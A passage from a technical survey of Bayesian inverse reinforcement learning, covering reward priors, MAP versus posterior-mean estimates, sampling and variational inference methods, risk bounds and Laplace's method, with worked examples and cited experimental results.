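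Restricting the form of the reward helps more. If the person's reward can depend only on their current location, as Ramachandran and Amir assume, then in the park example the difference in reward between park and home has to be 2, and only an added constant remains undetermined. Writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few features has a similar effect, since most shaped versions of a reward can't be written that way. This restriction is also an extreme prior, because it gives zero probability to any reward the features can't express.

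### What common priors assume

If an observer knows only the maximum size of the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax. If the observer doesn't want to set a maximum, they propose a prior of 1 for every reward, with no limits. This unbounded prior can't work with their likelihood, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. The posterior is therefore equally high along an infinite line, and its total is infinite.

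A bounded uniform prior can favour one conclusion over another, depending on its bounds. If w is uniform between 0 and 10, the observer starts out 90% sure that the walker prefers the quiet route, since the walker prefers it whenever w is above 1. Lowering the upper limit to 2 reduces this probability to 50%.

For the many problems that have a reward in only a few places, Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero. The logarithm of the Gaussian density falls with the square of the weight, −θ²/2σ², while that of the Laplace density falls linearly with its absolute value, −|θ|/b. This difference affects the MAP estimate, the value at which the posterior is highest. Here is the MAP estimate of w when every walk so far has been quiet, β = 1, and both priors have a standard deviation of 1.41.

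| Quiet walks | Uniform from 0 to 10 | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

At w = 0, the log-likelihood of one quiet walk rises at a rate of 0.73 per unit of w, while the Laplace log-prior falls at a rate of 1, so the MAP estimate stays at zero. Two walks are enough to make it positive. As w grows, the Gaussian penalty gets steeper and the Laplace penalty does not, so the Laplace prior eventually allows a larger weight. The Laplace prior suits an observer who has measured many features and expects most of them not to matter. However, only the MAP estimate can be exactly zero, and the posterior mean under the same prior would be positive after the first walk.

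Other priors encode more specific beliefs. For tasks with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir use a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, which makes most rewards either very low or very high. For adventure games, in which a player looks for treasure and avoids guards, they use the Ising model from physics. This prior treats two states that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, as neighbours and correlates their rewards, because most details usually don't matter. A Gaussian process prior drops the weighted sum and assumes only that outcomes with similar features have similar rewards. A prior can also favour simple combinations of a reward and a decision rule, but this causes problems of its own.

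### The peak or the average?

Methods that never mention a prior may still use one implicitly. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given the expert's complete optimal policy, returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. The algorithm's penalty on the total size of the rewards acts as that prior.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to most of the methods then in use. They made the likelihood proportional to exp(β × score), where the score measures how well a reward fits the demonstrations, and found the score and prior that reproduce each method.

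| Method | Score for fit | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled paths | How close the expert comes to the best possible total reward | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning | The same shortfall, or its square | Gaussian |
| Game-theoretic apprenticeship learning | How the best policy compares with the expert on its worst feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | How close predicted action probabilities are to observed frequencies | Uniform |
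| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

The table makes the hidden assumptions easy to compare, but most of these scores were not designed as probabilities. A true likelihood must sum to one over all possible demonstrations, whatever the reward, and exp(β × score) may not. The equivalence concerns only which reward ranks highest, and doesn't imply that the rest of the distribution measures anyone's uncertainty.

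Choi and Kim also argue that the MAP estimate is a better summary of the posterior than the mean. The posterior mean averages over all rewards, including infinitely many that disagree with the observed behaviour, so it may disagree with that behaviour too. Their example is a row of five states with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the first state. With γ = 0.9, it is always best to try to move right. The observer sees the expert do this in every state, knows the three middle rewards, and has Gaussian priors for the other two, centred on the true values with a variance of 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward chooses the other action in the first state and so stays there. With a uniform prior, the policy is wrong in the first two states. The MAP estimate gives the right policy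 in both cases.

The example is less damaging than it seems because the rewards also have to lie between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian with a variance of 1 is nearly flat over that range. Truncating the Gaussians to this range moves the prior means from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.47 and 0.54, so the observer initially believes that the two ends are about equally good.

Geometry gives another reason to expect the problem to go away with better evidence. The rewards that make a given policy optimal are defined by linear inequalities, so they form a convex region, and the average of points in a convex region is inside it. The posterior mean can leave the region only if a good part of the posterior is outside, which happens when the observer thinks the expert might well have made mistakes. In that case, departing from what the expert did isn't obviously wrong, and by Ramachandran and Amir's theorem the mean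 reward still gives the best policy on average. They also point out that the highest peak poorly represents a posterior with several peaks.

Choi and Kim compared the MAP estimate with the posterior mean on simulated grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells, with ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. With the Gaussian prior from which they had drawn the true weights, the MAP estimate had the smaller error in the weights in all four available comparisons, and acting on it always lost less reward. The differences in weight error were small (0.83 against 0.86 in one case). The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error when the prior and the likelihood are both right, so the likely explanations are chance, imperfect sampling, or a model that allowed for errors the simulated expert never made. With a uniform prior, the mean had the smaller error in the weights in all four comparisons, but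 the MAP estimate lost less reward in three of them.

In the same experiment, replacing the uniform prior with the true Gaussian prior when there were 36 weights reduced the MAP estimate's error in the weights from 4.45 to 0.83, but the reward lost rose from 0.13 to 0.16. The prior mostly shifted the estimate between rewards that led to equally good behaviour. With 576 weights and the same amount of data, the Gaussian prior reduced the error from 13.87 to 2.40 and the reward lost from 1.06 to 0.40.

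### Several people or several goals

Demonstrations often come from more than one person. If half of a group of walkers have w = 0.5 and half have w = 2, a single estimate for the whole group won't be accurate for anyone. With a hierarchical prior, the model treats each person's weights as a draw from a population, and estimates the population's average and spread along with each person's weights. A person's estimate is then close to the population average if they have only two recorded walks, but depends mostly on their own walks if they have two hundred.

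A single bell-shaped distribution fits poorly when people fall into distinct types, and the observer seldom knows how many types there are. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) therefore uses a Dirichlet process, which sets no fixed limit on the number of groups. Taking the demonstrations one at a time, the process assigns each to an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or to a new group, with its own reward, with a probability proportional to a constant α. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) applies the idea to one person with several goals. It divides a single record of behaviour into parts and explains each part with a much simpler reward than the whole would need.

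In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) simulated 20 demonstrations on a grid of coloured objects, ten by agents drawn to red and ten by agents drawn to blue. Their program alternates between reassigning demonstrations to groups and adjusting each group's weights. They set α to 5, which gives a prior mean of about eight groups for 20 demonstrations, but the program settled on two and sorted every demonstration correctly.

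It was much worse at recovering what the agents wanted. After scaling all weight vectors to length 1, the average distance between a true vector and the nearest estimate was 1.36. Vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, so the estimates pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones. This may be partly because the default grid contained no blue objects. An agent drawn to blue could only avoid red there, and no amount of behaviour on that grid could provide evidence about the weight on blue, so the posterior for that weight would be the same as the prior.

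With three types of agent, the sorting was poor, scoring 0.58 where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A grid that did contain all the relevant colours gave 0.48, because two of the types still behaved too much alike. When Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the work among eight processors, the program ran 4.8 times faster, but the score for two types fell from 0.80 with one processor to 0.14. The processors adjusted the weights separately, and the program then counted slightly different copies of a group as separate groups.

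### Measuring a prior

A prior that is meant to describe what people generally want should be measurable. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) tried to measure such a prior for the weight people put on others' interests. Their Utility Bayesian Model describes an observer who starts with a Gaussian prior over someone's weights, watches that person's choices, and updates with the Boltzmann model.

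One experiment tested whether people make inferences this way. In it, 83 participants predicted the choices of four programmed characters who divided points between themselves and another player. The model predicted the participants' guesses better than any of more than 15,000 alternatives in which an observer recognises only a few types of person. Its total error, measured by negative log-likelihood, was 5,811, against about 8,470 for the best alternative and 13,272 for random guessing.

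In a second experiment, 73 students played against each other. In each round, one player chose between two options that gave each player 1 to 5 points, while the other predicted the choice. They swapped roles between rounds. The payoffs were random, which matters for identifiability. If the total were always the same, giving more to the other player and reducing one's own lead would be the same act, and no analysis could tell generosity from a dislike of inequality.

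Stanley and colleagues then compared 526 formulas for the value of an outcome, built by switching 17 components on or off. The top-ranked formula has seven parameters. Four are weights on one's own payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind and being ahead, and three are exponents that let a large difference count for more or less than in proportion to its size. The best-known formulas from economics ranked no higher than 255th.

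That ranking depends on a questionable calculation. It uses the Bayesian information criterion, a score that includes a penalty for every parameter, and lower scores are better. Stanley and colleagues fitted separate parameters to each of the 73 students but applied the penalty for only one set. Counting all 73 sets raises the seven-parameter formula's score from 5,113 to about 9,570 and the best two-parameter formula's score from 5,882 to about 7,150, so the two-parameter formula ranks higher. The seven-parameter formula still fits the choices more closely, but the evidence that all seven parameters are needed is weaker than it looks.

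The estimated weights were as follows.

| | Choosers: mean (standard deviation) | What predictors expected at first |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.68 (0.37) | 0.46 |
| Other player's payoff | 0.05 (0.27) | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 (0.35) | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 (0.41) | −0.04 |

About a third of choosers had a negative weight on the other player's payoff. Predictors expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, but choosers on average minded being ahead more. A prior based on what people believe about each other would therefore favour the wrong order, at least for this group. The sizes of the weights are harder to compare than their order, because the two roles also had different levels of randomness, and β and the weights trade off against each other.

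Stanley and colleagues suggest that later studies could use such distributions as priors instead of a uniform one, but they would need some adjustment. When the researchers simulated players with known parameters and tried to recover them, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.86 for the weight on the other player's payoff, 0.60 for the dislike of being ahead, and below 0.4 for two of the exponents. The standard deviations in the table therefore include estimation error as well as real differences between people, so a prior that copied them could be too wide. A hierarchical model would separate the two. Also, the human players were students who earned course credit and knew they might meet the same partner again, which gives even a selfish person a reason to be generous.

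## How is the posterior computed by sampling or by fitting a simpler distribution?

The walker's posterior is easy to compute because it involves only one unknown number. If w can be anything from 0 to 10, an observer can multiply the prior by the likelihood at 100 values of w and divide each result by the total. With ten unknown weights, the same grid would have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ points. The total approximates the normalising integral

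p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ,

which is out of reach for more than a few weights.

Evaluating even a single grid point can take a lot of computation. The action-level model requires Q-values, so the observer has to solve a planning problem for each θ. The trajectory-level model requires a partition function over every possible path.

Sampling methods avoid computing the integral because it is the same for every θ and cancels when they compare two candidates. The partition function, which is the sum in the likelihood's denominator, depends on θ and doesn't cancel. For the walker, the quiet route has a reward of −3 whatever w is, so exp(β × reward) is also the same for every w, and a quiet walk is evidence about w only because the sum changes with w. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior includes this sum in the normalising constant, but later papers write it out.

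### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir sampled the posterior with PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithm. MCMC moves at random through the possible values of θ so that, in the long run, it visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability. In PolicyWalk, θ lists one reward for every state, and the walk moves between points on a grid.

1. Start from a random set of rewards and find the optimal policy for it.
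2. Pick a neighbouring set of rewards at random.
3. Calculate the Q-values of the current policy under the new rewards.
4. If some action now beats the one the policy prescribes, improve the policy until it is optimal again.
5. Divide the posterior probability of the new rewards by that of the old ones. Move if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio. Then return to step 2.

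For example, suppose the walker has taken the quiet route once, β = 1, the prior is uniform, and the sampler is at w = 1. The sampler always accepts a proposed move to 1.5, because the quiet route is more probable there (0.62 instead of 0.5). It accepts a proposed move to 0.5 only 76% of the time, because the quiet route's probability there is 0.38, and 0.38/0.5 = 0.76.

Keeping track of the policy reduces computation. For a fixed policy, Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so the same matrix can be reused until the policy changes. A small step in the rewards usually changes the policy only slightly, and a few rounds of policy improvement are enough to make it optimal again.

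Ramachandran and Amir proved that with N states and a uniform prior, PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps, provided the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If β stays fixed, smaller rewards describe a person who chooses more randomly, so this condition changes the model, although Ramachandran and Amir say it is not really a restriction because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. Raising β to compensate would restore the original model, but the bound in their proof would then grow exponentially with N. The guarantee is weak even where it applies, because with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1/N, the constant in the bound includes a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

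The proof also requires the logarithm of the posterior to be nearly concave, which rules out deep valleys between peaks. But Ramachandran and Amir say the posterior in these problems typically has several peaks. If the density between two peaks is a millionth of its height at either, a walk that takes small steps will rarely cross. It may explore one explanation of the behaviour thoroughly and never find the other, and the omission won't be detectable from the samples. Starting several walks in different places helps only if some of them start near the other peak.

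### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Finding Q-values from rewards requires planning, but finding rewards from Q-values takes one line of arithmetic:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′).

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) used this to build ValueWalk, a sampler that proposes Q-values and calculates the rewards they imply. Take the person who moves between home and a park, with γ = 0.5. Suppose ValueWalk proposes Q-values of 1 for staying at home, 2 for going to the park, 2 for staying there and 1 for going home. The best action in either place has a Q-value of 2, so each reward is the action's Q-value minus 0.5 × 2. The rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which describe someone who enjoys each hour that ends in the park.

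ValueWalk then calculates the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards, and accepts or rejects both together. The prior needs a correction because equal volumes of Q-values do not correspond to equal volumes of rewards. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the best actions, then

p(Q | D) ∝ p(D | Q) × p_R((I − γP)Q) × det(I − γP),

where p_R is the prior over rewards. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made little difference in practice.

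Because no step involves planning, the gradient of the posterior is also easy to calculate. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient to propose distant points that are still probable. This makes successive samples less alike than in a walk between neighbouring points. Bajgar and colleagues measured how long each method took to produce one effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw.

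| States in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times faster than PolicyWalk. Better proposals made it about 13 times faster, and working with Q-values multiplied that speedup by 24.

On the smallest grid, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors. The simulated expert always headed for a corner where the task ended. This could have been because the corner was rewarding, or because everywhere else was unpleasant and reaching the corner ended the task. The posteriors included both explanations, while a single estimate would have hidden one. The samples gave the corner a negative reward only when other states also had negative rewards.

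For tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that computes Q-values. Training took between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control problems, while a method that fits a distribution took 1 to 5 minutes. ValueWalk's sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, can also get stuck on one peak of the posterior, because the gradient steers it away from the low-probability regions between peaks.

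*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids Q-values when there are records of earlier tasks with known rewards, such as treatment goals in clinicians' notes. It estimates the likelihood from how often similar states and actions occurred under similar rewards. The posterior provably concentrates on rewards equivalent to the true one as the data grow. But the likelihood estimate for a candidate reward rests on little data if the candidate is unlike any of the earlier rewards.

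### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This seems to require knowing the posterior already, but Bayes' rule gives

log p(D) = E[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior),

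where E is an average over θ drawn from q. The left side does not depend on q, and the last term is never negative. The rest of the right side is therefore a lower bound on log p(D), known as the evidence lower bound. Raising it brings q closer to the posterior, and nobody has to calculate p(D).

The fitted distribution is often too narrow. Suppose the posterior for w has two equal peaks, at 0.5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A Gaussian that covers one peak and ignores the other has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. A Gaussian with the same mean and spread as the whole posterior has a divergence of about 23, because most of its probability lies where the posterior has almost none. The optimiser therefore picks one peak and reports a standard deviation of 0.2, although the true figure is 2.3. (A Gaussian fitted at one peak by Laplace's method would do the same.)

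Computing the likelihood inside the bound still requires Q-values. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) obtained them by training two neural networks together. One gives a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and the other gives a single estimate of each Q-value. A penalty with weight λ keeps the networks consistent by favouring Q-values whose implied rewards are probable under the first network. Their method, AVRIL, needs no planning or access to the environment. They acknowledge that it is theoretically suspect, since one set of Q-values can't match a whole distribution of rewards.

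*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL's objective to language models. According to the paper, a related difficulty is that the reward keeps changing while the Q-network learns from it.

In tests, AVRIL's distributions were much too narrow. On a nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that the true rewards of both the goal and an obstacle were extremely unlikely under its posterior. The posterior also depends heavily on λ. In a similar test, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that λ = 0.1 essentially returned the prior, while λ = 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states where sampling gave values between 40 and 64.

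### A distribution over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, combines variational inference with ValueWalk's idea of starting from Q-values. Its method, QVIRL, fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the optimal Q-values. For each state and action, a neural network gives the mean, the standard deviation and a vector used to calculate the correlation between any two Q-values. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves behaviour unchanged, so the data may determine the differences between Q-values but leave their overall level uncertain.

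QVIRL needs the value of the best action in the next state to compute rewards from Q-values, but the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. It uses Clark's 1961 method, which calculates the exact mean and variance of the maximum of two Gaussian variables, treats that maximum as Gaussian, and repeats the calculation with the next action. If two actions have independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger value averages 0.56. Using the value of the action with the highest mean would give 0 instead and, with γ = 0.9, overestimate the reward of the preceding step by 0.51.

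The likelihood needs an approximation too, because averaging Boltzmann probabilities over a Gaussian has no known closed form. For two actions whose Q-values differ by m on average, with variance v in that difference, QVIRL uses

p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βm / √(1 + 3β²v/π²))).

With β = 1 and m = 1, the probability of the better action is 0.73 if there is no uncertainty and 0.66 if v = 4. QVIRL takes the logarithm of this averaged probability, whereas the evidence lower bound averages the logarithm of the probability. QVIRL's objective is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound, and it penalises a wide distribution less than the evidence lower bound does.

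The main accuracy test used 100 random grids of 64 states, with five short demonstrations on each. Samples from ValueWalk served as the reference. On the scale used below, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Score of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
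| Its average score in the worst 10% of cases | 59.9 | 49.0 | −86.3 |
| Same measure for a risk-averse policy | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

QVIRL's intervals were about as reliable as those from sampling, although AVRIL benefited from a λ tuned on separate grids. QVIRL was less accurate about extreme cases. Its risk-averse policy gained only 0.7 points in the worst 10% of cases, well within the margin of error, while its average score over the reference posterior fell from 106.4 to 89.6. QVIRL also had the correct prior and β in these tests, so they measure how well it approximates the posterior but not whether the posterior would be right about a person.

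In a simulated Moon landing and a simulated motorway, QVIRL reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up when given 15 landings or 3 drives. Trained on screen images from two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations of each, QVIRL scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. There was no reference posterior for these larger tasks, so nobody knows whether QVIRL's uncertainty is accurate there.

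QVIRL is fast enough for many uses. The smaller tasks took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, Pong took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor, and Space Invaders took about 7 hours. But a Gaussian can't represent a posterior that is skewed or has several separate peaks. In continuous environments, the analyst also has to choose a weight for the divergence from the prior, and should supply extra data from places the expert did not visit, because QVIRL learns about uncertainty only where it has data. QVIRL also assumes that β is known. In a test with wrong values of β, underestimating the expert's reliability generally did less harm than overestimating it.

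### Sampled paths and ranked paths

A program can estimate the trajectory-level partition function from a sample of paths, as in the robot-arm experiment. To do this, it can sum exp(reward) over the sample, giving more weight to paths that its sampling procedure rarely produces. The estimate is poor when the sample misses paths that would have high reward under some θ.

Suppose the walker takes the busy route, and a program has sampled only busy routes because it searched for short ones. With β = 1, the correct probability of this choice is 0.62 if w = 0.5 and 0.27 if w = 2, so the probability of w = 2 should fall from 0.5 to 0.30. Without a quiet route in its sample, the program gives the choice a probability of 1 under both values and leaves the probability of w = 2 at 0.5. This is too high because omitting the quiet route inflates the probability of the choice most when w = 2. More samples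 help only if they include the missing kind of path, which gets harder as the number of dimensions grows.

Bayesian REX avoids the problem by using a different kind of evidence. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) start from pairs of trajectories in which one is known to be better, and treat each preference as a Boltzmann choice between the two trajectories.

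When the data are ranked pairs of demonstrations, the partition function has only two terms, and the likelihood requires no planning. Brown and colleagues also trained a neural network to turn each game screen into 64 features, then froze it and sampled only the weights on those features. The program sums the features along each trajectory once, so testing a new set of weights takes a few multiplications. With 12 ranked demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, it drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. A single sample from ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have taken more than ten hours on a graphics processor.

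The policies trained on the resulting mean rewards beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. In Breakout, the average score was 391, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. Rankings make this possible because they indicate what counts as an improvement, even when every demonstration is bad. On small grids with more than five optimal demonstrations, however, ordinary Bayesian inference did significantly better than the ranking-based method.

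Bayesian REX can be overconfident for two reasons. It treats the 64 features as certain, so its posterior leaves out uncertainty about whether they capture what matters. It also treats the 66 comparisons among 12 trajectories as independent, even though learning that trajectory A beats C adds little if A is already known to beat B and B to beat C.

Its posterior is also unreliable for behaviour unlike the ranked trajectories. In Breakout, the policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401, but its fifth-percentile return under the posterior was −370. None of the demonstrations had reached the upper layers of bricks, so the rankings could not rule out that hitting them was bad. A policy that never released the ball scored zero in the game, but its fifth-percentile return was 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of a weak policy that played. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked example of each behaviour,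 the fifth-percentile return rose to 289 for the good policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one.

### Limiting the loss from a wrong reward

Calculating fifth-percentile figures like these requires a posterior, not just a single estimate. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a related measure of how much a policy might lose. For each reward sampled from the posterior, they subtract the value of the policy under test from the value of the best policy for that reward. The 95% value-at-risk is the level this loss stays at or below with 95% probability.

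The observer in the earlier example gives w = 0.5 a probability of 70% and w = 2 a probability of 30%. A guide who chooses the busy route loses nothing if w = 0.5 and 1 if w = 2, so the 95% value-at-risk is 1. A guide who chooses the quiet route loses 0.5 if w = 0.5 and nothing if w = 2, so the value-at-risk is 0.5. The quiet route is therefore safer by this measure.

A percentile estimated from a limited number of samples is uncertain, so Brown and Niekum take a slightly higher value than the sample percentile. With 1,000 samples, they would use the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th to be 95% confident of covering the true 95th percentile. This calculation assumes independent samples, but successive MCMC samples are correlated, so the margin should be wider, especially if the chain moves slowly.

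They tested the method on 200 random grids. With one demonstration, the average bound on the loss was 0.94, and 98% of the bounds were at least as large as the actual loss. An older bound, which holds whatever the reward, would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the same loss. The comparison favours the Bayesian bound, because they drew the true rewards from the same distribution as the prior. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the bounds remained accurate with β between about 1 and 10, but often fell below the actual loss with β = 50, because mistakes count as strong evidence about what the person wants when β is too high.

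In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies using one demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes. Their bounds gave the top rank to a safe policy that preferred the right lane, followed by one that ignored other cars and then one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based only on average features ranked the safe policy last because its lane use differed most from the demonstration.

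The same calculation can show where more evidence would be most useful. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) calculate the value-at-risk for each possible starting state, request a demonstration where it is highest, and stop once it is below a chosen threshold everywhere. This avoids requesting demonstrations in states where the person's choice is uncertain but makes little difference. The program can also show the person a path and ask which parts of it are good. In simulated grids, choosing each such question took 0.01 seconds. A method that calculated the expected information gain took 866 seconds but learned more from each answer.

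*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses questions by how much they are expected to reveal about whether the learner's policy is close to optimal. It proves a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed for the policy to be probably close to optimal, even when the expert makes mistakes. Such methods depend on the posterior being wide enough. When *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared ways to choose up to 30 demonstrations on random grids, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten.

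## What is Laplace's method and how is it used here?

Laplace's method approximates an integral by replacing the function being integrated with a Gaussian that has the same height and curvature at the peak. The integral of a Gaussian has a simple formula, so the method requires only finding the peak and computing the curvature there, whereas sampling and variational inference both involve a long search through possible values of θ.

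Take the integral of exp(f(x)) over a single number x, and let x₀ be the point where f is highest. The slope is zero there, so close to the peak

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) − ½c(x − x₀)²,

where c = −f″(x₀) measures how sharply f bends downwards. The exponential of the right side is a Gaussian curve with variance 1/c, and therefore

∫ exp(f(x)) dx ≈ exp(f(x₀)) × √(2π/c).

The answer is the height of the peak times a width, and a sharply curved peak is narrow.

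With d unknown numbers, the curvature can differ between directions. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives at the peak, describes all of it. Along suitably chosen axes the curvatures c₁, …, c_d separate, so the integral becomes a product of d one-dimensional integrals, each with a width of √(2π/cᵢ). The product of the curvatures is the determinant |−H|, which gives

∫ exp(f(x)) dx ≈ exp(f(x₀)) × (2π)^(d/2) × |−H|^(−1/2).

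For the walker, suppose the prior for w is a Gaussian centred on zero with a variance of 2, β = 1, and the observer has seen one quiet walk. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood is

f(w) = −w²/4 − log(1 + exp(1 − w)).

The log posterior has zero slope at w = 1, where its curvature is 0.75 (0.5 from the prior and 0.25 from the walk). Laplace's method therefore approximates the posterior as a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/√0.75 = 1.15. Exact integration also gives a mean of 1, but a standard deviation of 1.20. For p(D), the integral that is intractable with many weights, Laplace's method gives 0.318 and exact integration gives 0.325.

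Researchers apply the same calculation to several different integrals, which are easy to confuse because all of them come up in inferring a reward.

| What the researcher wants | What varies in the integral | Where the expansion is centred |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a demonstration | The person's actions | The demonstration |
| New weights after a correction | The robot's trajectory | The robot's current plan |
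| Rationality parameter β | The person's push | The smallest push with the same effect |
| Posterior over θ | The weights θ | The MAP estimate |

Only the integral in the last row is over rewards. The others are over behaviour with the reward held fixed, so they approximate the partition function and do not directly measure uncertainty about θ.

### The likelihood of a demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, used Laplace's method to avoid adding up every possible path. They consider a person who makes a fixed number of continuous choices with certain results, such as the steering and pedal positions during a drive. If u lists all the actions and r(u) is their total reward, with β absorbed into the weights, the trajectory-level model is

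p(u | θ) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ,

where ũ runs over all possible lists of actions.

Finding the true peak of r would mean solving a planning problem for every θ. Levine and Koltun expand around the demonstration instead, which may lie a little way off the peak. Let g be the gradient of the total reward at the demonstration and H its Hessian. For a small change δ in the actions,

r(u + δ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

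This quadratic is highest at δ = −H⁻¹g, where it exceeds r(u) by −½gᵀH⁻¹g. Applying the formula for a Gaussian integral at that point gives

∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ ≈ exp(r(u) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g) × (2π)^(d/2) × |−H|^(−1/2).

Dividing exp(r(u)) by this cancels r(u), and the logarithm of the result is

log p(u | θ) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

(Levine and Koltun's final formula has |H|, but the line before it has |−H|, which is correct.)

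When the demonstration is near a peak, the first term is minus the reward the person could have gained by small adjustments. It is therefore never positive, and it penalises reward functions under which the demonstration was easy to improve. The second term favours reward functions with a steep peak. If every nearby alternative is much worse, the alternatives add little to the partition function and the demonstration gets a larger share of the probability.

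Suppose a walker can rest anywhere along a path and stops at 3.2 km. The reward for stopping at x is −½c(x − m)², where m is the walker's favourite spot and c is how much they mind missing it. This reward is already quadratic, so Laplace's formula is exact.

| Favourite spot m | c | Slope term | Steepness term | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 1 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.94 |
| 3 km | 25 | −0.5 | 1.61 | 0.19 |
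| 3 km | 400 | −8 | 3.00 | −5.92 |
| 4 km | 25 | −8 | 1.61 | −7.31 |

With the favourite spot at 3 km, the best value of c is 25. A walker with c = 1 would stop almost anywhere, while one with c = 400 would rarely miss the spot by 200 metres. The steepness term also rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, because a reward with no curvature has a log-likelihood of minus infinity.

The formula depends only on the reward's shape close to the demonstration, so a much better trajectory elsewhere doesn't affect it. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is too long. Under the exact trajectory-level model, the choice of route would be evidence that the driver doesn't mind distance. The approximation uses the turns as evidence but not the choice of route. As Levine and Koltun acknowledge, this loses useful information when the driver did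 pick the best route.

### Making the cost linear in path length

Calculating H⁻¹g directly takes time proportional to the cube of the path's length, so a path ten times as long takes about 1,000 times the work. The calculation is slow because an action affects the reward at its own step and, by changing the state, at every later step, so H has entries that link every pair of steps.

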